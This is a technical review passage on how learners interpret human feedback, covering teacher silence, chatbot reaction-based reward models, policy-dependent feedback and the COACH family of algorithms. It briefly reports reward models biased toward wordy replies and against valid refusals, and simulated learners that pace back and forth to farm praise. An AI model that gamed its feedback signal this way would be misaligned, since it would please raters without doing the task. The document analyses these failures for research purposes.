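The dog learned to carry out the command in 90% of tasks, but its teachers behaved very differently from those in the rat game. They were inactive in about four-fifths of the training sessions, responding to fewer than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones. Most of the other sessions were punishment-focused, a strategy that hardly anyone had used with the rats. Peng and colleagues suggest that the dog was often doing the right thing anyway, so people let it carry on.

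Their strategies also varied significantly with the command and with the size and speed of the dog's steps. So a learner can't measure m+ and m− once for each person and use those values in every task.

An inactive teacher's silence can still be informative. Someone with m+ = 0.95 and m− = 0.6 counts as inactive, but with e = 0.05 they are 1.5 times as likely to be silent after a right action as after a wrong one. If the teacher judged each step separately, ten silent steps in a row would be about 60 times as likely under a goal that made all ten actions right as under one that made them all wrong. But a teacher who has stopped watching is silent about everything, and the model cannot distinguish their silence from approval. That is a real risk here, since 71% of the workers' changes of strategy were towards saying less.

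### Silence from chatbot users

Chatbot users have no duty to teach, and whether they respond depends partly on the kind of reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that learned from "Love" reactions. A reply counted as 1 if the user gave it a "Love" and 0 if not. The model therefore predicts the chance that a user likes the reply multiplied by the chance that a user who likes it reacts (1 − m+).

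If m+ were the same for every reply, this would still rank replies correctly. But suppose 90% of users like a clarifying question and 1% of those react to it, while 60% like a long answer and 5% of those react. Then 0.9% of users react to the clarifying question and 3% to the long answer, so the model ranks the long answer higher even though fewer people liked it.

Developers have observed errors of this kind. The "Love" model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team used a separate safety model to counteract the bias. Nie and colleagues found that users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and react only to the final answer, which led their model to favour wordy replies over questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play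 and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply.

Other signs of approval, such as copying text, have the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are. A model of silence for chatbots would therefore need to estimate m+ separately for different kinds of reply, whereas SABL uses one value for everything a teacher sees.

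### Teachers who are unsure of the best action

A teacher may also not know exactly which action is best, and so praise anything close to it. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, model such teachers for actions that lie on a scale, such as the brightness of a lamp. The probability of praise falls with the distance d between the action and the teacher's favourite:

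P(praise) = k × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here k is the probability that the teacher praises their favourite action, and σ is the teacher's tolerance. The probability of a scolding rises with distance from the favourite, and the rest of the time the teacher gives no feedback. With a σ of 1, an action one step from the favourite is 61% as likely to be praised as the favourite, and an action two steps away is 14% as likely. With a σ of 3, the figures are 95% and 80%. Praise from a tolerant teacher is therefore weaker evidence about their exact favourite. SABL cannot represent this difference because it only classes actions as right or wrong.

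Estimating the tolerance, σ, along with everything else makes I-SABL's calculation intractable, so the team's algorithm, ABLUF, works in two steps. It first holds σ fixed and infers the favourite actions, much as I-SABL does. Then it holds the favourites fixed and adjusts σ so that the predicted fall in praise with distance from the favourite is closer to the observed fall.

Forty students used the system to set a lamp to one of ten levels for reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed an average of 6.0 steps to find the preferred level for each activity, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 14.7 for a method that treated the feedback as numbers. Students who set the level directly took 7.9 steps, apparently because they had to compare similar levels to find out what they liked.

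Some of ABLUF's lead over I-SABL probably comes from using the fact that level 5 is next to level 6, which I-SABL doesn't use. The students also had a button marked "No Feedback", so their silence was more deliberate than silence usually is. But ABLUF still beat the other methods when simulated teachers didn't follow its formula, as long as they praised the best action most often and scolded it least.

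### Inferring each person's strategy

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, extend the idea to anything a person does to teach a robot. The robot keeps a probability b(θ, φ) for every combination of a target θ, which is what the person wants to teach, and a teaching strategy φ. When the person takes action u in situation x, the robot updates them all:

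new b(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) × P(u | x, θ, φ)

In one example, a person points to one short screw, and the robot has to sort the others into short and long. Some people point to any short screw, while others choose the longest screw that they would still call short. If someone of the first kind points to a 4 cm screw, the robot can conclude only that the boundary is probably no lower than 4 cm. With someone of the second kind, it can conclude that the boundary is close to 4 cm. The robot can't tell from one choice which kind of person it is working with. But if someone keeps choosing screws of nearly the same length over several turns, they are probably marking the boundary.

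In simulations with 100,000 people, a robot that inferred both the boundary and the strategy made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone. When 90% of people marked the boundary but the robot's initial estimate was only 50%, it still ended up doing better than a robot that assumed everyone marked the boundary.

A second simulation is less convincing. In it, each person's strategy was a number between −1 and 1 that described whether their demonstrations favoured low-reward or high-reward places. Losey and O'Malley compared their method with robots that assumed −1 for everyone or +1 for everyone. They did not include a robot that assumed 0, which is the usual assumption in earlier work and the middle of the range from which they drew their simulated people.

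No real people took part in either simulation. Losey and O'Malley also assume that each person's strategy stays constant and that the robot's actions can't change it. They suggest relaxing the first assumption by giving older evidence less weight. This would help a robot adapt to a teacher whose habits change, but the robot still couldn't anticipate that its own improvement might change them.

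## Feedback that depends on how the learner has been behaving

A teacher who praised the kitchen robot last week for putting a glass on the worktop may scold it for the same thing today, because it has since learned to use the cupboard. Feedback is policy-dependent if its sign or size for the same action changes with how the learner has been behaving. A survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), contrasts this with policy-independent feedback, which depends only on the quality of the action. TAMER assumes policy-independent feedback, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that Advise and SABL do too.

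Before 2017, the main evidence for policy dependence was that teachers tend to praise less as training goes on. They may do this because the learner has little left to improve, but they may also be getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would praise an action after one history of behaviour and punish it, in the same state, after another, a change that fatigue could not easily produce.

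### The virtual dog experiment

The team asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. The grid was two squares high and five wide, according to a team member's thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020). The dog started one square to the right of the bottom left corner, and the yellow square was in the bottom right corner, with two green squares between them.

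A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares and reached the goal in three moves. A "good" dog stepped up and went around them, which took five. An "alright" dog also went around, but first stepped left, away from the goal, and took seven.

The team told participants that earlier training had left their dog bad, alright or good at the task, and showed them examples of each behaviour. Participants then watched the dog make the journey three times and gave feedback after every move. They used a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. The slider always started at zero, which was marked "Do Nothing".

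The dog followed a script, whatever feedback it received. On the first two journeys it behaved as its label suggested, and on the third every dog took the alright route. The team compared the scores for the first step of the third journey, a step to the left. All participants judged the same move from the same square, and according to Wang the team had assigned them to the three groups at random. If feedback depended only on the action, the groups should have given similar scores.

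| Behaviour on the first two journeys | Mean score for the step left | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The tests against zero are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the ranks of the scores and so don't assume a bell-shaped distribution. In a separate test, scores differed among the three groups (p < 0.01). After correction for multiple comparisons, scores after bad behaviour differed from those after alright behaviour and those after good behaviour (p < 0.01 for both). The alright and good groups did not differ significantly.

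The medians show the effect best. If the slider's labels were evenly spaced, as they were in the similar experiments by Ho and colleagues, praise was at +25 and scolding at −25. The typical participant therefore praised the step left if the dog had been walking over the green squares, and scolded it if the dog had already stepped left twice. But a sizeable minority must have punished the improved dog, because its mean rating was 9.8, far below the median of 24.

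The evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence that people approved of the step after bad behaviour. The test for approval was one-sided, because the team had predicted a positive score. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

Neither the published paper nor Wang's thesis gives the number of participants. The means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest roughly 15 to 20 people in each group, so the experiment was probably small. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the result, since nobody had rated more than 14 moves before the one whose rating was analyzed.

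A learner that assumes feedback doesn't depend on its policy would misread scores like these. If it averaged the scores from the bad and alright groups with equal weight, the step left would get about −4, which is close to neutral. Under Advise, the "right" labels from one group would largely cancel the "wrong" labels from the other.

### Three teaching tactics

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback is useful as well as common. They identify three tactics that animal trainers and behaviour therapists deliberately learn, all of which require the teacher to consider the learner's current habits.

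With **diminishing returns**, the teacher gradually reduces praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. This saves the teacher effort, and according to MacGlashan and colleagues, it also removes the need for separate periods of training and use. The teacher can let the learner work and respond only when something needs attention.

With **differential feedback**, the trainer responds in proportion to how much the learner's behaviour has improved or worsened. Strong praise or a sharp scolding after a large change directs the learner to the behaviour that matters most and conveys some urgency.

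In **successive approximation**, a teacher rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement on the learner's current behaviour, then withdraws the praise or starts to criticise. Rat trainers use this tactic. It always gives the learner a direction to move in, even if the best behaviour is too rare to find by chance. MacGlashan and colleagues call the tactic "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to the algorithms of that name.

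These tactics come from a textbook on behaviour modification, so they are what experts recommend. The dog experiment tested only whether untrained people do something similar to successive approximation.

### How an advantage reproduces the tactics

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, because feedback equal to the advantage would automatically follow all three tactics. In the kitchen robot's choice, for example, leaving the glass in the sink is worth 0, putting it on the worktop is worth 5 and putting it in the cupboard is worth 8.

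Suppose the robot uses the sink 90% of the time and each of the other places 5% of the time. The value of its policy is

V = 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.65

The advantage of the worktop is then 5 − 0.65 = +4.35. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation for a robot that has moved on to the worktop and one that has moved on to the cupboard.

| Robot's usual choice (90% of the time) | Value of its policy | Advantage of sink | Advantage of worktop | Advantage of cupboard |
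|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.65 | −0.65 | +4.35 | +7.35 |
| Worktop | 4.90 | −4.90 | +0.10 | +3.10 |
| Cupboard | 7.45 | −7.45 | −2.45 | +0.55 |

The last column shows diminishing returns. Feedback for using the cupboard falls from +7.35 to +0.55 as the robot uses it more often, and would reach zero if the robot always used it.

The feedback is differential, meaning that its size depends on how much better or worse the action is than the robot's usual behaviour. A robot that usually uses the sink gets more praise for jumping to the cupboard than for moving to the worktop. Its penalty for using the sink is only 0.65, because the teacher has come to expect that, but the penalty is 7.45 for a robot that usually uses the cupboard.

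The worktop column shows successive approximation. Choosing the worktop earns strong praise at first, almost none once it has become a habit, and criticism after the robot has learned something better. The feedback turns negative when the value of the policy passes 5, the value of the worktop. For a robot that never uses the sink, this happens as soon as it starts using the cupboard at all.

The preprint by MacGlashan and colleagues gives the general argument for any three actions of increasing value. It assumes that the learner already behaves perfectly in every other state, so a policy's quality depends only on its choice in this state. The assumption matters in longer tasks because an action's advantage depends on what the learner will do afterwards. If the bad dog stepped left and then went back to its old route across the green squares, the step would only have wasted two moves. Participants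 had seen the alright route in the examples, so they probably recognised the step as the start of it.

### Does human feedback behave like an advantage?

The results of the dog experiment fit this model in one group but are harder to reconcile with it in the other two. For a dog that used to cross the green squares, stepping left is an improvement, so its advantage is positive, as the scores were. For the alright dog, which always steps left, the advantage of doing so again is zero, but participants gave an average score of −18.3, clearly below zero. For the good dog, stepping left is a deterioration, so its advantage is negative. The model therefore predicts the lowest scores in this group, but the average was −10.8, higher than the alright group's.

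The order of those two averages is weak evidence against the model. With 15 to 20 people in each group, a gap of 7.5 points is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. MacGlashan and colleagues had predicted only that scores would be higher after bad behaviour. The clearly negative score for unchanged behaviour is a bigger problem for the model, because it is too far below zero to be chance.

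Wang suggests this happens because trainers may become disappointed with a learner that stays at the same level for a long time, and so respond with nothing, or even punishment, to behaviour they used to accept. Participants in the alright group had already had two chances to scold the dog for stepping left, and the dog, which was scripted, ignored them. If they expected their scolding to work, then by the third journey they were comparing the dog with the better dog it should have become, and by that standard stepping left was a failure.

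Feedback could then still be an advantage, but relative to the policy the teacher expects instead of the one the learner has. This would also explain why the alright and good groups gave similar scores, since both would expect a good dog. The learner would then have to know what its teacher expected in order to interpret the feedback.

A simpler rule explains the scores equally well. People may praise a learner that has done better than last time, and otherwise judge it against the best it could do. Someone following this rule would praise the step left after bad behaviour and scold it in the other two groups, without estimating how often the dog takes each action.

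The experiment can't distinguish this rule from an advantage, because in each group the dog had stepped left on both of the earlier journeys or on neither. A stronger test would have people give feedback to learners that take the same action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. If feedback is an advantage, praise for the action should fall steadily as the action becomes more common. If people only notice whether the latest attempt is better than the one before, the overall frequency should matter much less.

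### Praise that continues after the learner has improved

Advantages also have a property that people's feedback often lacks. In any state, the advantages of a learner's actions average to zero when each is weighted by how often the learner takes it. For the robot that usually uses the sink, the sum is

0.9 × (−0.65) + 0.05 × 4.35 + 0.05 × 7.35 = 0

A teacher whose feedback matched the advantage would therefore give as much blame as praise throughout training, and would give a perfect learner no feedback.

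In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people teaching the steadily improving dog kept praising correct steps even after days of perfect behavior. On a scale from −1 to 1, with ordinary praise at 0.5, a correct step on the path still earned about 0.65 after two perfect days. In a different group, it earned about 0.43 after seven perfect days. Praise was falling by about 0.05 a day, and at that rate it would have taken about nine more days to disappear.

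The participants seem to have known how good the dog was. They rated its ability at the end of each day, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true probability of choosing a correct action. A correlation shows only that the ratings rose and fell with the dog's ability, so participants may still have underestimated a perfect dog. But for the advantage to be 0.65, they would have had to think it was still making serious mistakes.

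These results fit better with the view of Ho and colleagues that praise tells the learner an action was correct. A correct step stays correct however often the dog repeats it, so praise has no reason to reach zero. But the simplest form of this view cannot explain why praise falls at all, or why people in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues both praised and scolded the same step.

Ho and colleagues' final experiments provide another test, because some learners mastered the task while others kept turning back to collect more praise. For a learner that often turns back, each step forward is a larger improvement on its usual behaviour, so a teacher whose feedback reflects advantage should praise that step more. In the first version of the experiment, learners that maximised reward received about the same feedback for correct steps as learners that treated feedback as evidence (p = 0.86).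 The change in praise over the days did not differ significantly between learners in any version.

The test is not fully decisive, because both kinds of learner stayed on the path and differed mainly in whether they finished. In the first version, people gave slightly larger rewards to learners that could plan. This is also consistent with feedback that follows the advantage, since those learners did worse than the other reward maximisers. Still, if feedback followed the advantage closely, the difference in rewards should have been larger, given how differently the learners behaved.

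Teachers may give both kinds of feedback, praising the learner partly for being correct and partly for having improved. That would explain why praise declines but doesn't stop, and why a dog that has just stopped crossing the green squares is praised for taking a slow route. These experiments didn't measure how much each part contributes. Wang concedes that human feedback is richer than an advantage and sometimes unpredictable, and calls better models of it a promising subject for research.

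### Judging the learner's ability

Teachers may also respond to what they think a learner can do, which may differ from what it has been doing. Wang compares the dogs to school pupils. A pupil who usually gets a C is happy with a B, but one who usually gets an A+ is not. The teacher might judge each grade against the pupil's record, as an advantage does, or against the pupil's talent.

Ho and colleagues discuss psychological experiments by Meyer and others on how people interpret praise and criticism. People who believed the teacher didn't know their ability took praise as a compliment. If they believed the teacher did know it, praise made them feel less able and criticism made them feel more able, because a teacher criticises a decent performance only if the pupil could do better. Ho and colleagues suggest that their model could include this effect by making feedback depend on both whether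 the action is correct and how competent the teacher believes the learner is. A correct action might then draw criticism, but only from a teacher who thinks the learner is competent.

The dog experiment cannot separate the effect of competence from that of past behaviour, because participants read a label for the dog and then watched it behave accordingly. A participant might have scolded the good dog for its detour after reading the label alone. People also corrected a robot that placed shapes in holes more readily when it was competent. The robot had no label, but people could judge its competence only from its behaviour, so that experiment cannot separate the two either.

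The distinction matters when a learner can do better than it has been doing. Suppose an update lets the kitchen robot reach the cupboard, but it goes on using the worktop. Its policy has not changed, so the advantages are the same as before, but a teacher who has read about the update may begin to scold it. If the learner treats that scolding as a negative advantage, it will wrongly estimate that using the worktop is worse than its usual behaviour, even though using the worktop is its usual behaviour.

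### Seeing actions instead of a policy

A teacher could give an exact advantage only by knowing the probability of every action the learner might take. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would require looking inside the learner, and say that in practice teachers estimate its policy from the actions they see. Even a careful estimate can be wrong, because a robot that uses the cupboard 90% of the time has a 35% chance of using it ten times in a row, and a teacher who has seen only those ten attempts will think it always does.

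People also find some aspects of a policy easier to judge than others. Participants in the experiments by Ho and colleagues tracked the dog's ability closely, but their ratings of its day-to-day improvement had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the true changes. This is less of a problem for the advantage model, in which the teacher has to estimate current ability, than for a model in which the teacher rewards improvement since yesterday. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from users than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

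How a learner displays its behaviour can make the estimate worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a learner, built on the COACH algorithm, that always takes its most probable action while a person is training it. The algorithm's theory calls for sampling actions at random from the policy, but this produces mixed sequences of behaviour that are hard for a teacher to interpret. Showing only the most probable action makes the learner easier to judge but hides how uncertain it is.

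Suppose the kitchen robot's policy gives the cupboard a probability of 40%, the worktop 35% and the sink 25%. The policy has a value of 4.95, so the cupboard has an advantage of about +3 and still deserves plenty of praise. But if the robot always takes its most probable action, the teacher sees it use the cupboard every time. A teacher who follows the tactic of diminishing returns will soon stop praising it, even though the policy is still closer to choosing at random than to always choosing the cupboard.

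## Algorithms that put feedback in the place of the advantage

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use an estimate of the advantage. If a teacher's judgement is roughly an advantage, the learner can use it as that estimate and do without a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues based the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea.

### Deriving the update

A policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Let ρ be the expected discounted return from the start of the task. The gradient ∇ρ is the direction in which a small change to θ raises ρ fastest. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues proved that

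∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. Since ∇π(a|s) equals π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s), the inner sum is an average over the actions the learner takes:

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The learner can therefore estimate the gradient by acting. After each action, it multiplies the gradient of that action's log-probability by the action's Q-value and moves θ a small distance in the resulting direction.

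The learner can also subtract a baseline v(s) from every Q-value. As long as the baseline depends only on the state and not on the action, the average stays the same, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) v(s) = v(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

The usual baseline is V(s), and subtracting it from the Q-value gives the advantage. Without it, the kitchen robot would become more likely to use the worktop each time it did, because the worktop's value of 5 is positive. It would come to prefer the cupboard only because the cupboard's increases were larger. With the baseline, a single update is more likely to move the robot toward the better action.

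In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second model that learns V from the rewards. The critic estimates the advantage of each action as r + γV(s′) − V(s). COACH has no critic and no reward, and uses the teacher's feedback f instead:

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

Suppose the kitchen robot keeps one preference number for each place, and the softmax function turns the three numbers into probabilities. If the feedback equals the advantage, each preference changes on average by α × π(a|s) × A(s,a). For the robot that uses the worktop 90% of the time, the advantages of the sink, worktop and cupboard were −4.90, +0.10 and +3.10. Multiplying them by the robot's probabilities of choosing each place (5%, 90% and 5%) gives average changes of −0.245, +0.09 and +0.155, times α. The preference for the cupboard rises more than the preference for the worktop, although the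 robot tries the cupboard only once in twenty attempts.

### What the proof assumes about the teacher

COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback for each action averages Q(s,a) − v(s) under the learner's current policy. This result, from MacGlashan and colleagues, follows directly from Sutton's theorem.

This condition allows for some human failings. Random errors do no lasting harm if they average to zero, and neither does general kindness, because adding 5 to every judgement only changes the baseline. But the condition rules out other systematic errors, and it requires the teacher to adjust their feedback as the learner's policy changes. It also rules out a teacher who scolds less often than they praise, because COACH treats silence as zero and the missing scoldings raise the average feedback for bad actions only.

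The virtual dog experiment gives little reason to think that people meet this condition exactly. COACH can still work when they don't. In a single decision like the kitchen robot's, it learns to choose the cupboard as long as the cupboard always gets the highest average feedback. Praise that continues after the robot has learned to use the cupboard only makes it more likely to keep doing so. A teacher who praises the worktop as warmly as the cupboard is a bigger problem, because the updates then don't push the robot towards either one.

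### Real-time COACH

A robot may act thirty times a second, far faster than anyone can judge it. Real-time COACH, the version for practical use, repeats four steps:

1. The learner picks an action at random according to its policy and carries it out.
2. It adds up any signals the teacher gave during that step, so two presses of "good" count double. The total is f.
3. It looks up the state and action from d steps earlier, to allow for the teacher's reaction time, and adds them to a running record called an eligibility trace: e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s).
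4. It updates the policy using the whole trace: θ ← θ + α f e.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older actions fade from the trace. The learner keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the teacher chooses which one each signal applies to. The teacher can make this choice with a separate control, or it can be built into the signal. For example, a "very good" button could always reward a longer stretch of behaviour.

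Traces help when a teacher responds only now and then, but they also bring back part of the problem with treating feedback as a reward. With a trace, each action receives credit for the feedback that follows it:

f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

This is a discounted return with λ in place of γ. If the feedback is exactly the advantage, the later terms average to zero and add only noise, but they don't average to zero if the teacher praises too freely. The corridor teacher's feedback made pacing worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.82, so COACH would favour pacing too with a λ of 0.95 per move.

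### A simulated test with three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises reward. The learner had to cross a grid eight squares wide and five high. The goal gave a reward of +5, and each of the six squares on the direct route gave a reward of −1. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback: the task's own rewards, a judgement of each action that included +1 whenever the action was optimal, or the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. The team ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

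| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards | Learned | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Judgement of each action | Did poorly, because it avoided ending the attempt | Learned slightly better than COACH | Learned |
| Advantage | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

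As expected, each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback that suited it. The more useful result is that COACH worked with all three kinds, although it needed a trace for the first.

The comparison with TAMER is less certain. The paper's update for TAMER in this test adds each signal to a running total, whereas TAMER normally adjusts a prediction of the signal. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the test shows how an algorithm other than TAMER responds to advantages.

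### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The team then used Real-time COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The teacher, one of the paper's co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot's input was a set of visual features, rather than raw images, which the team had designed around the colours of two objects, a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

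Three of the behaviours were simple. In "push–pull" the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near. In "hide" it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a distant one. In "ball following" it went to the ball.

The other two behaviours combined parts that the teacher had trained separately. For "alternate", the teacher first trained the robot to approach the ball and turn away from it, then did the same with the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot went back and forth between them. For "cylinder navigation", the teacher trained the robot to follow the ball and then used what animal trainers call lure training, leading the robot to the cylinder with the ball and giving a single +4 for the whole journey.

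With the same settings throughout, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the teacher spent checking the result. TAMER learned the three simple ones but neither of the combined ones.

TAMER failed at the combined behaviours for different reasons. In "alternate", it lost some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In lure training, its signals didn't reach back far enough. TAMER divided each signal among actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, while the +4 signal in COACH used a trace with λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to fade by half. COACH's ordinary signals used λ = 0.95, which fades by half in under half a second. An algorithm can use a long trace without treating feedback as an advantage, so the lure result is weak evidence about whether feedback is an advantage.

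The robot also used a shortcut that the convergence result doesn't cover. It changed the preference for the chosen action directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. Leaving traces aside, both rules make the same change on average if the feedback is exactly the advantage. But if the teacher is generous to every action, the shortcut favours whatever the robot already does most often, while the original rule tolerates such generosity.

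### Why mild praise made TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a case to show how TAMER forgets. They wanted the TurtleBot to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to move forward when it could see only the cylinder. They first trained it to stay still with the ball alone, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. Then they trained it to move forward with the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

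TAMER predicts how much feedback an action will get, so praise that falls short of the prediction lowers it. Suppose the robot predicts 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 arrives, and TAMER moves its prediction halfway towards it:

4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5

Moving forward now has the higher prediction. COACH does not compare the praise with a prediction, so any positive signal, however small, makes the action it applies to more likely. If the robot stays still with a probability of 70% and α is 0.5, the same reward raises that probability to about 76%.

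This matters most when the teacher praises less as the learner improves, as the co-author did. A teacher whose praise stayed equally strong would not have triggered this failure. The example shows how unlearning happens, but not how often ordinary teachers would cause it.

COACH has the opposite weakness. Silence changes nothing, so a teacher who wants to get rid of a habit has to scold the robot for it or praise an alternative. Scolding also has little effect once a habit is firm. With a softmax policy, the change in an action's preference is proportional to 1 − π(a|s), so if the robot takes an action 99.9% of the time, each scolding changes the preference only a hundredth as much as it would at 90%.

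### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* extends COACH to learners that see only raw images. The extended algorithm, Deep COACH, makes three main changes to help a neural network learn from very little feedback.

Before teaching begins, part of the network learns to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the environment. The team then freezes that part, so feedback only has to train two small layers of at most 30 units each.

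The learner also stores up to ten steps of its behaviour each time the teacher responds, and trains on the stored steps repeatedly. A correction factor accounts for how much more or less likely the learner has become to take those actions since they were stored.

Finally, a bonus for randomness keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so a few signals are enough to change the robot's first choice. This addresses a problem in the team's experiments, where the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action no matter how much feedback it received.

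Two of the developers taught the learner in a simplified room in the game Minecraft. One task was to find a gold block in the middle of the room, and the other was to walk clockwise around the edge. Each took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Over five trials of the first task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach the block reliably, but the original COACH did not. Over three trials of the second, Deep COACH walked around the room fairly steadily, although it sometimes cut across the middle late in training. Deep TAMER stopped often, and in some trials it lost the behavior it had learned and never regained it.

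As the learner improved, the teachers gave less feedback, and most of their early feedback was negative. The team describes this feedback as policy-dependent. But the teachers knew how the algorithm worked, and almost any teacher will give less negative feedback to a learner that makes fewer mistakes.

Some of the changes weaken the link to the theory. The learner doesn't sample its actions during training, so the baseline no longer cancels, and a teacher who approves of everything reinforces whatever the learner currently does.

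Stored feedback is a problem too, because the correction factor adjusts for the change in the action's probability but not for the change in what the teacher would say. The teacher praised the kitchen robot for using the worktop back when it mostly used the sink. That praise still pushes the robot towards the worktop after it has learned to use the cupboard, even though the worktop's advantage is by then −2.45.

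*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes the same difficulty in D-COACH, which has a similar name but learns from corrections such as "further left". An old correction can push the policy in the wrong direction if the policy has changed since the correction was given. D-COACH therefore stores only recent corrections, and a later version learns to predict how the teacher would correct the robot's current behavior.

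The papers' own authors did all the teaching in the TurtleBot and Minecraft studies, so at most three people taught the learners, and all of them knew what kind of feedback the algorithm needed. The TurtleBot results are qualitative, with no count of successes and failures. Poole and Lee (2021) add in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that it is unclear how COACH compares with later versions of TAMER. These studies show that an expert can train a robot quickly with COACH, but not that an untrained person can, although the case for the algorithm rests on how untrained people give feedback.

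### When the feedback is not an advantage

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined how COACH behaves with three kinds of teacher feedback: the immediate reward, a label that is 1 if the action matches the teacher's intended policy and 0 otherwise, and the advantage.

They accept the original argument for the advantage. With the other two, they say, COACH converges but can settle on a poor policy, because it ignores the task's discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ is greater than 10, so γ must be above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 9 and right 10, but COACH chooses left because it counts later rewards in full.

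That assumes a trace that doesn't fade. Setting λ to 0.5 would give the right answer here, since λ discounts later feedback just as γ does. But Shah and colleagues point out that in the theorem γ also gives less weight to states that the learner reaches later, which λ can't do.

Their alternative, E-COACH (the E stands for "episodic"), does both. It starts a new trace for each attempt, never lets it fade, and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ:

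θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

With rewards as feedback, this makes the same average change as REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, so it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (where the gradient is zero but some changes would still help). With advantages as feedback, the later terms average to zero, so the result is the same.

The proof for right-or-wrong labels is weaker. It assumes that E-COACH finds a nearly optimal policy for the feedback, although the earlier proof guarantees only a local optimum. It also assumes that a learner that always acts correctly collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is false if the task ends at the goal. In the corridor, with γ at 0.99, three correct steps earn 2.97, while stepping forward and back forever earns 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. From the tile next to the charger, finishing earns 1, while stepping back and forward forever earns γ/(1 − γ²). The second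 is larger when γ is above about 0.62, so a learner that maximises these labels should then never reach the charger. Knox and Stone's remedy, which restarts the learner when it reaches the goal without ending the task, would make the second assumption true.

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH only with simulated feedback, on a 10-by-10 grid, where it learned under all three kinds of feedback. In live training, its discount would weaken later feedback. For a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, with γ at 0.99, feedback ten seconds into an attempt has about 5% of the weight of feedback at the start, so the teacher might see it have little effect.

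### Where advantages come from in current systems

By 2026, many robots learned from some combination of human judgements and advantages, but the large systems mostly computed the advantage instead of taking it from a person, partly because judging takes people's time. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two operators supervising twelve robots at once. One watches the robots, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes, and the other takes remote control when a robot needs help. Neither has time to judge individual movements, so a trained model divides the robots' own attempts into stretches where the robot makes progress, stands idle, heads towards failure or recovers from it. The useful stretches become training data. Across four tasks, the system reached success rates of 80% to 95%.

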